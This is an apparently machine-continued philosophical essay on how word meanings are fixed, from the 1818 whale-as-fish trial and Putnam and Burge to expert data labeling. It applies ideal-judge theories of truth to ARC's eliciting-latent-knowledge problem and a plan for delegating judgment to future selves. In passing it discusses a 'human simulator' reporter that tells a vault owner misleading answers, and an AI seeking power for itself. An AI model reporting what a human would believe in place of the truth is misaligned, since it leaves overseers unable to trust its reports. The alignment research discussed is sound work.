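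The historian D. Graham Burnett (2009), who wrote a book about the case, sorts the people with a claim to know about whales into naturalists, whalemen, merchants and ordinary New Yorkers. Samuel Mitchill, the country's most prominent naturalist, testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". According to *Trying Leviathan* (Anderson, 2010), a review of Burnett's book of the same name, Mitchill's main reasons were that whales produce milk, bear live young, have lungs and have a horizontal tail.

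The two whalemen disagreed. According to *Whales on trial* (Marcus, 2018), Captain Preserved Fish had concluded from his own observations that whales were not fish. The other whaleman said that as far as he knew they were, and that his industry had always called them fish. *Cutting the World at Its Joints* (Najafi and Burnett, 2007), an interview, also recounts how a lawyer challenged a scientific witness who had mentioned fishermen, artisans and men of science. The lawyer asked whether the witness had ever paid attention to the much larger class of people who were none of these.

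Because the law was new, the men behind it could come to court and explain what they had meant, but they disagreed. Gideon Lee, a tanner who had first called for the law, said he had meant it to cover whales. Peter Sharpe, the legislator who got it passed, had wanted it to cover only fish oil in the narrow sense.

The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice. It gave no reasons, but Anderson suggests several. New Yorkers generally used "fish" for any sea creature, while New Englanders, who hunted whales, tended to distinguish whales from fish. Judd also seemed to be trying to avoid a fee. He asked for a new trial. Meanwhile, after lobbying by whale-oil merchants, the legislature limited inspection to fish liver oil. The judge refused Judd's request, taking the change as a sign that the old law had covered whale oil.

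In 1818 there was no obvious reason to classify an animal by its milk and lungs rather than by its fins, its shape and the water it lived in, so the verdict was not simply a defeat of science by ignorance. Naturalists agreed that whales were mammals, but they had reached this conclusion by different and debatable methods. Experts classifying the kangaroo, for example, could disagree about whether its pouch or its way of moving mattered more (Ritvo, *All the Fish of the Sea*).

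Mitchill's answer also holds up less well today than it seems to. Anderson points out that whales are more closely related to trout than sharks are. If "fish" names a whole branch of the family tree that includes both trout and sharks, then it includes whales too. A biologist who classifies strictly by descent has to accept this or say that there is no such group as fish. Deferring to the best experts could therefore give a different answer now than it would have in 1818.

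Whalemen were experts too, and they classified animals by what mattered to their trade. Burnett found that in the 1820s and 1830s they generally used the word "whale" only for species they could kill and sell. A man could write in his journal that he had seen plenty of finbacks and sulphur-bottoms but no whales, although a sulphur-bottom is a blue whale. A zoologist would call this a mistake, but the captain could learn what he needed from it.

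In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the United States Supreme Court decided a similar case in which nobody disputed the science. Importers had paid the 10 percent vegetable duty on their tomatoes and wanted it back because fruit was duty-free. In its opinion, which FindLaw reprints, the Court accepted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine. But people grow them in kitchen gardens and eat them with dinner rather than as dessert, so the Court ruled that they were vegetables in common language. It turned to common language only after two witnesses with 30 years in the business testified that "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special meaning in the trade.

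### Elms, gold and arthritis

The two courts let ordinary usage decide what a law meant. In much of everyday speech, however, people rely on experts for the meaning of their own words. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, says he can't tell an elm from a beech. He thinks of both as common trees that shed their leaves. Yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms, and if he pointed to a beech and called it an elm, he would be wrong. Since his ideas of the two trees are the same, Putnam argues that the difference in meaning comes from his community, where some people can tell the trees apart and the rest depend on them.

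Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labor. Most people who wear gold rings want real gold, but few can test for it, and they don't need to as long as somebody can. He compares words like "gold" to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, and words like "chair" to a hammer, which one person can use. Words can also move from one group to the other. Before modern chemistry, nobody was an expert on what counted as water.

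Putnam's most famous example is set in that earlier period. On a planet he calls Twin Earth, the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. In 1750, an English speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts when they said "water", but Putnam holds that they were talking about different liquids. When the speaker on Earth pointed to the liquid in a glass and called it "water", she meant that liquid and anything that was the same liquid, however much research it might take to find out what was the same. If she had called XYZ "water", she would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

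Tyler Burge extended the argument to what people think as well as what they refer to. *Foundations of Mind*, a review of his collected essays, retells the case. A man asks his doctor whether he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor says arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, so the man drops the idea and asks what else might be wrong. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that uses "arthritis" differently. There, he says in a passage quoted in MIT course notes, the man would not believe he has arthritis in his thigh, even though he would utter the same words.

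Some philosophers reply that the patient has his own concept of arthritis, which can apply to the thigh, so his original belief was true. But he doesn't defend that belief when the doctor corrects him, as he could if he had simply been using the word in his own way. Others say he may have made an ordinary mistake about the disease rather than about a definition. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks the argument does not come close to showing what its supporters claim.

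People can defer to experts in two ways, which correspond to the evidential and constitutive readings of the endorsement standard. A person may ask a botanist about a tree because the botanist knows more about it. She may also let the botanist's usage fix what her own word "elm" means. The first kind of deference doesn't require the second, just as I can use a thermometer to find out whether I have a fever even though the thermometer doesn't determine what "fever" means.

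### How far people defer

Putnam and Burge relied on their own sense of what a speaker would say. Experiments on ordinary speakers give more mixed results. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked people about liquids like the one on Twin Earth, and people tended to say that such a liquid is water in one sense but not in another. Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä found in Twin Earth experiments that people weigh both appearance and underlying nature, and that their judgments come in degrees. Nick Braisby found that when people classified living things after genetic changes, they deferred to experts only under some conditions and also deferred to non-experts.

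If these results are right, Putnam describes one of the ways people use a word like "water", and a plain yes or no about whether XYZ is water would leave out part of what they think. An AI asked that question would do better to say that XYZ quenches thirst but is chemically different from water.

### The learner as the last expert

Putnam remarks in passing that one could treat the 1750 case as a division of labor across time, with speakers depending on chemists who had not yet been born. This idea offers a good defense of the endorsement standard, because the idealized learner would be a later expert of the same kind. If she told the owner of the vault that the stone on the pedestal was not a diamond, she would be correcting him in his own language, as the doctor corrected the patient.

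The defense depends on Putnam's own condition that pointing to a sample fixes the meaning of "water" only if most of what people have been calling water is the same liquid. Otherwise, a fallback has to settle the meaning. "Miasma" fails this condition because the outbreaks blamed on it included flu, cholera and other diseases with different causes. Later experts therefore had no single hidden thing to discover, and ARC's rule about guests who fall ill together serves as a fallback. New Yorkers' use of "fish" also fails the condition, since the sea creatures they had in mind had little in common except living in the sea.

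Even where the condition holds, somebody has to decide what counts as "the same". Suppose a model predicts better when it sorts water by the weight of its hydrogen atoms. A learner who adopted its categories might say that a glass of heavy water isn't water, while a chemist would call it a kind of water, even though both know all the facts about the glass. The learner's answer is a correction only if the person who asked cares about the distinction she has learned to make.

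One way to tell whether an expert has corrected a mistake or changed the language is to see whether the asker defers to the expert. Burge's patient gave up his claim as soon as he heard the definition, whereas Gideon Lee could have accepted everything Mitchill said about lungs and milk and still wanted whale oil inspected. The test is imperfect, because people sometimes defer to a confident expert for no good reason, or refuse to defer to one they dislike. According to Burnett, Mitchill came out of the trial a laughingstock, which would have made it harder for people to weigh his evidence.

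Two English philosophers later disagreed about the whale case. William Whewell was content for whalemen and scientists each to keep their own way of speaking, but John Stuart Mill wanted a single usage. In Burnett's paraphrase, Mill thought we should aim for the categories of a person who knew everything about the objects and had no particular interest in any of their characteristics.

Mill's classifier closely resembles the idealized learner. Burnett objects that it is hard to say who could have such knowledge, since "we all get hungry". Questions like the jury's raise another difficulty. Someone with no interests has no reason to put whale oil inside or outside an inspection law, because the law exists for people who buy oil. To answer such a question, the learner needs the asker's interests as well as the knowledge of Mill's classifier.

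### When experts label the data

AI developers face a version of the jury's problem whenever they pay people to label examples for training or testing a model. They can hire experts or ordinary people, but hiring experts doesn't always settle the matter, because experts sometimes disagree.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares experts, crowd workers and language models. Three communication specialists each made 1,050 judgments, using the same criteria and rating scales as the crowd workers. They mostly agreed, but their disagreements were reasonable enough that the paper advises against treating expert labels as ground truth. It uses the median of the three ratings as a reference instead, which is a sensible compromise, though it hides cases where one specialist saw something the other two missed.

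Ordinary annotators disagree a good deal as well. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and their average agreement was 0.33 on a measure called Cohen's kappa. Kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

   κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people chose between two equally common labels, they would agree half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.33 would mean they agreed in about 67 percent of cases. A language model acting as judge did best where people were unanimous. On a yes-or-no version of the task, it scored 0.93 when all five annotators agreed and 0.755 when only two of the five had chosen the winning label. A model judge's high average score may therefore come mostly from easy cases.

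Annotators disagree for several reasons, which call for different remedies. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), trainee linguists marked evaluative language in texts from several fields, and in some fields their agreement was below 0.50. The paper attributes this partly to their level of English, their interest in the work and fatigue, and suggests that they may not have understood specialized terms. An expert or a rested annotator could fix such errors. But when specialists in empathy disagree after careful thought, consulting one more may only produce another opinion.

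Experts' labels also depend on what the experts have seen. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. It takes its original labels from peer review at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and then has experts relabel some of the proposals without seeing anything else. Scoring the same model answers against both sets of labels can show how much a model's score depends on whose judgment counts. Against the labels from experts who saw only the proposal, LLaMA-3.3-70B recognized every sound proposal but only 5.4 percent of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt lowered the first figure to 74.4 percent and raised the second to 55.6 percent. The idealized learner's knowledge of the case likewise has to be specified along with her expertise.

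Experts are expensive, so developers would like to use them only where it matters. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) has several language models label the same utterances and measures their disagreement on a scale from 0, when all give the same label, to 1, when all give different ones. With three models, a two-to-one split scores about 0.58. The paper then ranks the labels by the disagreement around them and gives more expert time to those with more disagreement.

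This saves effort where some models are right and others are wrong, but it can't find a mistake that all of them share. If every model had learned the word "fish" from New Yorkers of 1818, they would all call a whale a fish, the score would be 0, and nobody would consult Mitchill. Several human simulators looking at the same faked footage would also agree with one another.

### Choosing whose usage counts

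A reasonable rule is to follow experts when a word names a kind of thing whose underlying nature matters to the asker, and ordinary speakers when it names a purpose or an everyday category. A jeweler should decide whether a ring is gold, and people who cook should decide whether a tomato is a vegetable. In the vault example, a gemologist should decide whether the stone is diamond or glass, but only the owner can say whether a lab-grown diamond of the same size would serve as well.

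Many words, including "fish", do both jobs. The rule then gives no answer until somebody decides which job the word is doing, which is what the two sides in New York were arguing about. The law's purpose helps a little. If it was meant to keep bad oil off the market, the most useful witnesses were people who knew whether whale oil was likely to be contaminated, rather than naturalists or the general public. But Lee and Sharpe had both worked for the law and still disagreed about its purpose.

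Purposes also depend on hidden facts. Parents who ask "Is this toy safe?" know what they mean, but they may well need a chemist to find out whether the paint contains lead. In such cases, ordinary speakers can decide what counts as safe, and experts can decide whether the toy meets that standard. This division is less clear when the expert discovers a danger that the parents hadn't considered in deciding what counts as safe.

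Another objection to letting experts draw the lines is political. One of Maurice's lawyers asked what would stop naturalists who had moved whales out of the fish from demanding that orangutans be allowed to vote, since some naturalists placed them in the same genus as humans. Burnett reads this as a thinly veiled reference to the dispute in New York over whether free Black people should be allowed to vote. The lawyer's argument was ugly, but he correctly assumed that whoever defines a category may also decide who gets the rights attached to it. Ordinary usage is no safer, since ordinary voters and politicians were excluding people.

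The rule has a more basic problem when only an AI has the concept. A buyer who doubts one jeweler can go to another, and the jury in New York heard two whalemen contradict each other. But if a single model is the only source of a concept, everyone who understands it learned it from that model or by studying the model. Their agreement would show that they had learned the same lesson, and showing that the lesson was right would take other evidence.

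## Defining truth as what an ideal judge would believe

On the constitutive reading of the endorsement standard, the learner's verdict makes an answer correct, so it doesn't matter that everyone who understands a model's concept learned it from that model. Philosophers have discussed a more general version, in which a statement is true if and only if an ideal judge in ideal conditions would believe it. This version has some strange consequences, several of which affect questions the vault's owner might well ask.

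### From color to truth

The idea is most plausible for color. Many philosophers think that a tomato is red because people with normal eyesight would judge it red in good light. They call concepts like red response-dependent, because whether something falls under them depends on how people respond to it. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989. Shape seems different, since a table can be square even if everyone who looks at it thinks otherwise.

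In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, Ali Hossein Khani traces the contrast back to Plato. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Euthyphro thinks the actions are pious because the gods love them, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. People who hold the evidential and constitutive readings can likewise agree that the learner endorses exactly the correct answers, but disagree about whether the answers are correct because the learner endorses them or the reverse.

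Hilary Putnam proposed something similar for truth in general in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). People once had good reasons to think the Earth was flat, so truth can't be whatever it is reasonable to believe at the time. Putnam suggested that truth is what it would be reasonable to believe in ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to the frictionless surfaces of physics, which we can approximate but never build.

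Realists object that there may be truths that nobody could know. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* is the statement that Julius Caesar's heart skipped a beat as he crossed the Rubicon. A realist holds that this is either true or false, even though we have no evidence either way. On a view like Putnam's, it is true if someone well placed to check, such as a doctor with an ear to Caesar's chest, would have believed it.

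### When the test changes the result

But a doctor who grabbed Caesar in the middle of the river might have made his heart skip a beat. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope described in 1978. A definition commits it when it defines a fact by what would happen under some condition, and bringing about that condition could change the fact. Many philosophical definitions have a form that allows this mistake. Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* gives the general pattern, in which a thing has some property just because it would respond in a certain way in certain circumstances.

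A common example is a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. We need good light to judge its color, but when we switch on the light, it turns green to match the carpet. If "red" means "would look red in good light", the chameleon was not red in the dark, although we assumed it was.

The fallacy can be harder to notice when the condition concerns what someone believes. According to one theory, a person knows something only if her justified belief has no defeaters. A defeater is a true statement that would undermine her justification if she had good reason to believe it. Suppose it is raining in Lima. Ana has never thought about the weather there, and she knows that she doesn't believe it is raining there. If she had good reason to believe it was raining there, she would no longer be justified in thinking that she didn't believe it. The statement that it is raining in Lima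 is therefore a defeater, and the theory wrongly implies that Ana doesn't know she lacks this belief.

### Why conditions would always have to be ideal

Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, made a similar argument against this definition of truth in 1982. The version below follows Brogaard and Salerno's reconstruction in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy* (2005). Suppose that, in every possible situation, a statement is true if and only if an ideal judge would believe it if conditions were ideal. Let I be the statement "conditions are ideal".

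1. The definition applies to every statement, including I. So I is true if and only if the judge would believe I if conditions were ideal.
2. Consider any possible situation in which conditions are ideal. I is true there, so by step 1 the judge would believe I if conditions were ideal. They are, so she does believe it.
3. This holds for every situation with ideal conditions. So if conditions were ideal, the judge would believe that they were.
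4. Step 3 is the right-hand side of step 1, so the left-hand side is true as well. Conditions are ideal.
5. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 depended on how our world happens to be. So conditions are ideal in every possible world.

Ideal conditions include a judge, so the definition implies that an ideal judge necessarily exists. Plantinga concluded that only a believer in God could sensibly accept the definition. Most philosophers who define truth this way don't believe in such a judge, so the argument is a reason for them to give up the definition.

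Plantinga's own premise was about an Ideally Rational Scientific Community, and the blog post *Plantinga on Antirealism* (2013) objects that a much simpler argument would do. Such a community would surely notice its own existence, so by the definition it exists. The one advantage of the longer argument is that step 2 derives the judge's awareness of her conditions from the definition instead of assuming it.

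In *Truth* (1998), the philosopher Crispin Wright describes a problem with defining truth as what an ideal judge would believe. The thought "conditions are not ideal" seems obviously true, but no ideal judge in ideal conditions would believe it. He adds that some versions of the coherence theory, which explains truth by how well beliefs fit together, have the same problem. If "true" means "what someone with a perfectly coherent and complete set of beliefs would believe", then it can't be true that nobody has such a set.

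### The learner who denies that she is missing

The endorsement standard has the same problem. Let N be the statement "No human has ever learned this model's concepts", which is true of the vault's predictor. The standard counts N as correct if a human who had fully learned the concepts would endorse it. She would deny it, because she would have learned them herself. The standard therefore counts N as incorrect and "Somebody has learned this model's concepts" as correct.

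This problem also arises outside logic. Before approving a plan, the owner might ask whether any human understands how it works. If no human does, the correct answer is no, but the learner would understand the plan, so a reporter that met the standard would answer yes. Questions about the limits of human understanding are among the most useful an owner can ask, and a false yes could be dangerous.

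Someone could reply that the standard is a rule that happens to work in our world, and that nobody meant it as a definition of truth for all possible worlds. This would block Plantinga's argument, because step 2 applies the definition to imagined situations. It doesn't help with N, because we don't need a definition of truth to know that a person who had spent years learning the concepts would be aware of having done so.

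Learning the predictor's concepts can also change what is in the vault. Suppose it takes ten years, and the owner sells the diamond in the fourth year to pay for the lessons. If the learner were then asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, they would say no, although it is there tonight. Putting a date in the question fixes this case. After ten years, the learner could still work out where the diamond was tonight if somebody had kept a record of the predictor's computation.

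A date doesn't help with questions about the future, which the owner needs answered before choosing a plan. Suppose the owner is about to carry out a plan that will let a thief in, and asks, "Will the diamond be gone tomorrow?" The true answer is "yes." But someone who had learned the model's concepts in time to answer would have foreseen the theft and warned the owner, who would have rejected the plan. The diamond would then be safe, and the learner would answer "no." Under the standard, "no" is therefore the correct answer in our world, where nobody warned the owner and the diamond will disappear. The owner could avoid this by asking whether the diamond would be gone if the plan went ahead, since a warning doesn't change what the plan would do.

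Another problem arises if it is impossible for a human to learn the concepts. On the philosopher David Lewis's preferred account, an "if it were" statement is true whenever its condition is impossible. It would then be true that a human who learned the concepts would endorse "the diamond is there", and also true that they would endorse "the diamond is gone", so both answers would be correct. This problem doesn't arise if the model is merely too large for a human brain, because a larger brain is possible. But a judge with such a brain might be very different from the person who asked.

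### Waiting until somebody has learned

Wright's solution to the chameleon problem is to move the good conditions to the front of the formula. Let L be the statement "a human has fully learned the model's concepts", and let E(p) mean that she endorses the answer p. The endorsement standard, as stated so far, is

   p ↔ (if L were true, E(p) would be true)

where ↔ means "if and only if". In Wright's form, it becomes

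   L → (p ↔ E(p))

where → is an ordinary "if … then". For the chameleon, the new formula implies that when the light is on, the animal is green if and only if people judge it green, which is right. It also handles N. If somebody has learned the concepts, N is false and she denies it, so her verdict and the fact agree.

The drawback is that the formula has no consequences when nobody has learned the concepts, as in our world. An "if … then" statement of this kind is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the formula holds no matter which answers count as correct. It therefore can't show that the human simulator is wrong about the diamond, which is what the standard was for.

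This is much less of a problem for color. Wright's good conditions are ordinary ones, such as outdoor light, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. We can carry a tomato outside to find out its color, and we are confident that moving it won't change the color. We can't do the same for a question about the vault, because no idealized learner is available. We would need a further argument about what she would have said and whether her learning would have left the vault as it is.

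### Judging our world from outside

An ideal judge can judge a world other than her own. Peter Railton and Michael Smith used this idea in theories of value, which explain what is good for a person by what she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. A person lost in the mountains needs a map, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't. Railton therefore considers what the informed version would want for her actual self. Smith's example is a squash player who loses badly and feels like hitting his opponent with the racket. A perfectly calm version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the actual player to leave the court because he might not control himself.

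The same change to the endorsement standard gives

   p is correct in our world ↔ (if L were true, the learner would judge that p holds in our world)

When the learner considers our world, she sees that nobody here has learned the model's concepts, so she endorses N. She also sees that nobody warned the owner, so she answers that the diamond will be gone. Plantinga's argument no longer works either, because step 3 is about what the judge believes about her own world, but step 4 needs her to believe it about ours. Christiano and colleagues also separate the people who evaluate an outcome from the world they evaluate.

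The learner lives in a different possible world and can't visit our vault, so someone has to specify what she knows about it. If her information includes the diamond's location, her verdict just repeats a fact that was already there. If it includes only the predictor's full computation, her verdict will be wrong whenever the predictor is. This may be good enough for ELK, where the goal is to find out what the model knows, but a definition of truth can't depend on the model being right.

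Theories of value mostly avoid this problem. Railton and Smith can give the adviser every ordinary fact about the player and his opponent, because they want to explain what the player should do, and those facts don't include the answer. Someone defining truth can't give the judge a list of truths to start from.

### Leaving some questions out

We can also keep the original standard and apply it only to statements that the learning wouldn't affect. Two assumptions are enough to make the standard work for such a statement p.

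1. p is true in our world if and only if it would still be true if somebody had learned the concepts.
2. If somebody had learned the concepts, she would endorse p if and only if it was true in her situation.

Together, the assumptions imply that p is true in our world if and only if she would endorse it. "The diamond was on the pedestal at midnight" satisfies the first assumption if the learning starts after midnight. N doesn't satisfy it, and neither does the prediction that the diamond will be gone tomorrow. The owner can still find out about N by asking around.

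This is a sensible repair, but the constitutive reading is still circular. To check the first assumption, we have to know what it is for p to be true in our world, which the standard was supposed to define. The evidential reading isn't circular, because it doesn't make the truth of p depend on the learner.

### Whether any such definition can escape

Plantinga's argument assumes that one set of ideal conditions serves for judging every statement. Putnam seems to have meant something more modest. Good conditions for judging whether there was a chair in his study, for example, were being in the study with the lights on and nothing wrong with his eyes. In *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (2000), Wright says that many commentators misread Putnam as holding the view they associated with the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce, who is usually taken to hold that truth is what investigators would agree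 on in the end.

If every statement has its own good conditions, step 1 fails. The conditions for judging whether there is a chair may differ from those for judging whether the light is good enough to see chairs, so we can't put I in place of p. As Brogaard and Salerno report, Wright replied that the argument would still work if the two sets of conditions were ever the same, and challenged defenders of the definition to show that they never are.

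The philosopher Michael Rea challenged the definition with the statement "Somebody has all the evidence needed to judge any statement". He assumed that ideal evidence can't be mistaken, and argued that nobody could have such evidence against this statement without having all the evidence there is, which would make the statement true. So ideal conditions for judging the statement guarantee that it is true, and a version of Plantinga's argument then shows that it is true in every possible world. Defenders of the definition can reject the assumption about evidence, and some also reject a principle of classical logic that Rea used.

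Brogaard and Salerno avoid both disputes by using the statement "Conditions are ideal for judging at least one statement". If conditions are ideal for judging this statement, then they are ideal for judging at least one, so the statement is true. Plantinga's reasoning then implies that it is true in every possible world, so every possible world contains somebody who could do the judging, and a universe without minds is impossible.

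Brogaard and Salerno consider several ways to save the definition. If only sentences and beliefs can be true, it may be harmless that there are no truths without minds, because there could still be facts without them. But the argument shows that there are no worlds without minds, which rules out mindless facts too. Giving up the law of excluded middle, as some critics of realism do, doesn't help because the proof never uses it. A defender might also try to block step 3 by claiming that ideal conditions for judging the troublesome statement are impossible. But conditions are already good enough for judging it, as anyone reading it can confirm. Brogaard and Salerno conclude that saving the definition would require a massive revision of logic.

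The proof covers definitions of the form "p is true if and only if the judge would believe p if conditions were good". It doesn't cover Wright's conditional formula or the judge who looks at our world from outside, which have different forms, although each has the drawback described above. The example is also less worrying for the endorsement standard than N is. Somebody in our world can judge at least one statement, so a reporter would do no harm by saying so. The false answers come from statements like N, which the learning itself would make false.

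Wright has also defended a notion of truth that depends on evidence but not on ideal conditions. He calls a statement superassertible if somebody could have evidence for it that would survive any further checking or new information. "Nobody had learned this model's concepts by tonight" would be superassertible, because our evidence for it would still be good after somebody learned them.

This notion requires a change in how we use "not". A statement that fails the test isn't true, so its negation has to be true. If we could show that no evidence of a skipped beat would ever turn up, we would have shown that Caesar's heart did not skip a beat. Wright accepts this consequence in *Response to Commentators* (1996). He compares it to a rule in intuitionistic mathematics, where proving that a statement can't be proved counts as proving its negation. In the vault example, the rule would let a reporter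 treat a complete lack of evidence for a theft as proof that there was none, even if a careful thief had left no evidence.

### Whether the judge makes the answer or finds it

If Wright's conditional formula holds for a concept, the judge's verdicts always match the facts when conditions are good. We still don't know whether the verdicts determine the facts or track them. Khani sets out Wright's test for this as four conditions, and the verdicts determine the facts if all four hold.

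1. Anyone who has the concept can know the formula just by thinking about it, without experiments.
2. The description of good conditions has real content, so it can't be "whatever makes the judge right".
3. The description doesn't assume any of the facts that the judge is supposed to settle.
4. Nothing else explains why the first three conditions hold.

In Wright's view, color meets the conditions because anyone who understands "red" knows that red things look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Shape fails the third condition because a person usually has to look from several sides to judge a shape, and so has to assume that it doesn't change in the meantime. Several people could avoid this problem by looking at the same moment, but shape also fails the first condition, which is a deeper problem. We can measure the sides and angles of a table, and we trust the measurements over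 how it looks. We know only from experience that looking and measuring usually agree.

Pain satisfies the first three conditions but fails the fourth. A person who judges that she is in pain is right because she feels it directly, and her judgment doesn't create the pain.

Whether a diamond is on a pedestal is more like a question about shape than one about color. If someone walked into the vault, reached for the diamond and found nothing there, she would be right to reject any contrary verdict from a person who had only studied the model. The learner's verdict may well match what she finds every time, but we would have to discover that. "Fully learned" is also hard to define. If it means learning whatever it takes to answer correctly, the second condition fails. If it includes the predictor's findings about tonight, and one of these is that the pedestal is empty, the third condition fails.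 Even a learner who was never wrong could be like the person in pain, who is right because of what she has access to.

The constitutive reading seems reasonable for the question of whether a café is *gezellig*, since the answer may well depend on how people who have mastered the word respond to the café. Wright's test doesn't tell us whether "good" works the same way, because he denies that moral qualities are like either colors or shapes. This is inconvenient, since people might most want an ideal judge for questions about what is good.

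The constitutive reading, on which a statement is true because a learner would endorse it, can't cover every statement. On this reading, the diamond is gone because the learner would say so. But "the learner would say so" is itself a statement. If it too were true only because a learner would endorse it, that endorsement would depend on a further one, and so on. So at least some facts about what learners would say must hold without anyone's endorsement.

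### A translation that exists anyway

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that a correct translation exists between the predictor's net and the person's. Suppose an AI describes the world as strings moving in four dimensions. On ARC's view, it is still describing a universe that contains tables and apples. An AI clever enough to discover that physics could easily work out the translation, much as physicists can get from quantum theory back to ordinary objects. The hard part is finding a way to reward the AI for giving the correct translation.

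This is an evidential reading, on which N is true simply because nobody has learned the concepts. The learner's denial of N is poor evidence about our world, because N is false in her world only as a result of her learning. Plantinga's argument doesn't apply, because this reading doesn't define truth by what a judge would believe. Demski's ideal reporter also avoids the problem, because the probability P_H(X | z) doesn't depend on anyone having worked it out.

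Learning can still change the vault, but those cases become ordinary measurement problems. A scientist who knows that her instrument disturbs a sample can correct for it or measure something else. Similarly, the owner can ask what the plan would do if it went ahead.

The evidential reading needs, among other things, a separate account of what makes a translation correct, which the constitutive reading provides by definition. ARC's intuition that two nets that predict well must both match reality is fairly convincing for diamonds, because a diamond's location affects what cameras record. It is less convincing for concepts that make little difference to any prediction, since a net could predict well without representing anything that corresponds to them.

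Second, on the evidential reading the learner can be wrong, so we need a reason to believe her. A good record on the vault runs people already understood wouldn't be enough. For the other runs, we would have to argue from how she had learned and what she could now see in the model's computation.

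## Handing judgment to a series of future selves

A learner would be easier to believe if her judgment changed a little at a time and somebody checked each change. An appendix to ARC's 2021 report describes a plan based on this idea. A person chooses someone to trust with a decision, usually herself the next day. That person chooses the next, and so on. The last person in the series judges what the first could not understand.

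Christiano and colleagues wanted such a plan because narrow elicitation can't answer questions like "How good are the consequences of this action?" The answer may depend on events in the far future that nobody alive today could describe. If people met an alien form of life, for example, they might need new concepts to decide whether it mattered morally. But a person today can already tell whether the next 24 hours would go well for her, and the plan never requires her to make a harder judgment than that.

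### How the series works

The plan assumes that developers have a reporter that answers narrow questions honestly. It then has four steps.

1. The AI considers many actions and predicts a possible world for each. Most of these worlds contain people who could take over the decision, such as "me tomorrow if the AI locks the door" and "me tomorrow if it doesn't".
2. Today's person asks the reporter what happens to each of these people, and picks her favorite. If one of them has missed a meal and the other has eaten, she will probably pick the one who has eaten.
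3. Her favorite picks a favorite in the same way. This person lives in the future and can't be asked, so the AI predicts the choice.
4. The AI repeats step 3 many times and then takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Someone who is about to die, or who thinks a friend would decide more wisely, can choose another person instead of their own future self, and a later delegate can choose a machine. Because the future is uncertain, each choice leads to a range of possible delegates, each with some probability, so the plan needs a rule for combining their opinions when they differ. Christiano and colleagues think finding such a rule is hard but possible.

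The AI only has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and let them decide later how to use these. It doesn't have to predict in detail what they will think centuries from now. An AI that wanted power for itself would also have to reason about a long series of successors, its own future copies. Christiano and colleagues therefore hope that an AI working for people would have little more to work out.

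The report lists several assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy has to be easy, even while the AI pursues complicated plans. People have to accept a future in which AI systems take care of the basics and otherwise wait. The AI and the people involved also have to be able to reason about the situation at roughly the report's level. Waiting may be the hardest of these in practice, because a government or company that expected to gain by acting first would have a reason not to wait.

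### Small errors over many steps

Christiano and colleagues accept that the series may go wrong if each person makes small errors. Suppose there is one choice a day, and each has a 1 percent chance of being bad, independently of the others. The chance that every choice so far has been good falls to about 37 percent after 100 days (0.99¹⁰⁰) and below 3 percent after a year. If the chance of a bad choice were only one in 1,000, it would take about ten years to fall below 3 percent.

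They reply that ordinary life carries the same risk. What people do today affects who they will be tomorrow, so anyone who hopes to become wiser relies on the same "bucket brigade". In ARC's plan an AI also acts on people's choices, but people can still change as cautiously as they would without it. Christiano and colleagues care most that cautious people do not fall behind everyone else.

The comparison is fair, but the 37 percent is too low if people can recover from errors. Suppose a series that has gone wrong has a 10 percent chance at each step of getting back on track. In the long run, it will be on track a share r / (r + e) of the time, where r is the chance of recovery and e is the chance of error. With a 1 percent chance of error, that is 0.10 / 0.11, or about 91 percent.

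But an error can be corrected only if somebody notices it. A delegate who wrongly believes that the diamond is in the vault can open the vault and look, but one who has stopped caring about something will see nothing to correct, and will probably choose a successor who doesn't care about it either. In ordinary life an old friend might object, but ARC's plan gives today's person no say after her first choice. She could demand a veto, but she could only use it sensibly on questions she understood.

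The series might also end in different judgments without anybody making a mistake. Two copies of the same person who learn the same things in a different order might come to disagree about facts, about where the boundary of a concept lies, or about what is worth having.

### Whether they would agree about facts

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, people with different opinions will come to agree if they see the same evidence and update by Bayes' rule. Suppose Ann is 99 percent sure that the vault's lock jams one night in ten, and gives the remaining 1 percent to one night in five. Ben considers the same two rates but is 99 percent sure of one in five. The lock then jams on 30 of 300 nights, which is about 60,000 times as likely if the rate is one in ten as if it is one in five. Ben's odds for one in ten go from 99 to 1 against to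 about 600 to 1 in favor, and he now agrees with Ann almost completely.

The theorem measures disagreement by the event on which two people differ most. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines this distance for Ann's probabilities P and Ben's probabilities Q as

   d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(D) − Q(D)| over all events D

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) also gives the condition, absolute continuity, which requires Ann to give zero probability to every event to which Ben gives zero probability. Ann can then be certain that the distance between their updated opinions will shrink to zero. If Ben had ruled out a rate of one in ten from the start, no number of nights could have changed his mind. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is also close to necessary.

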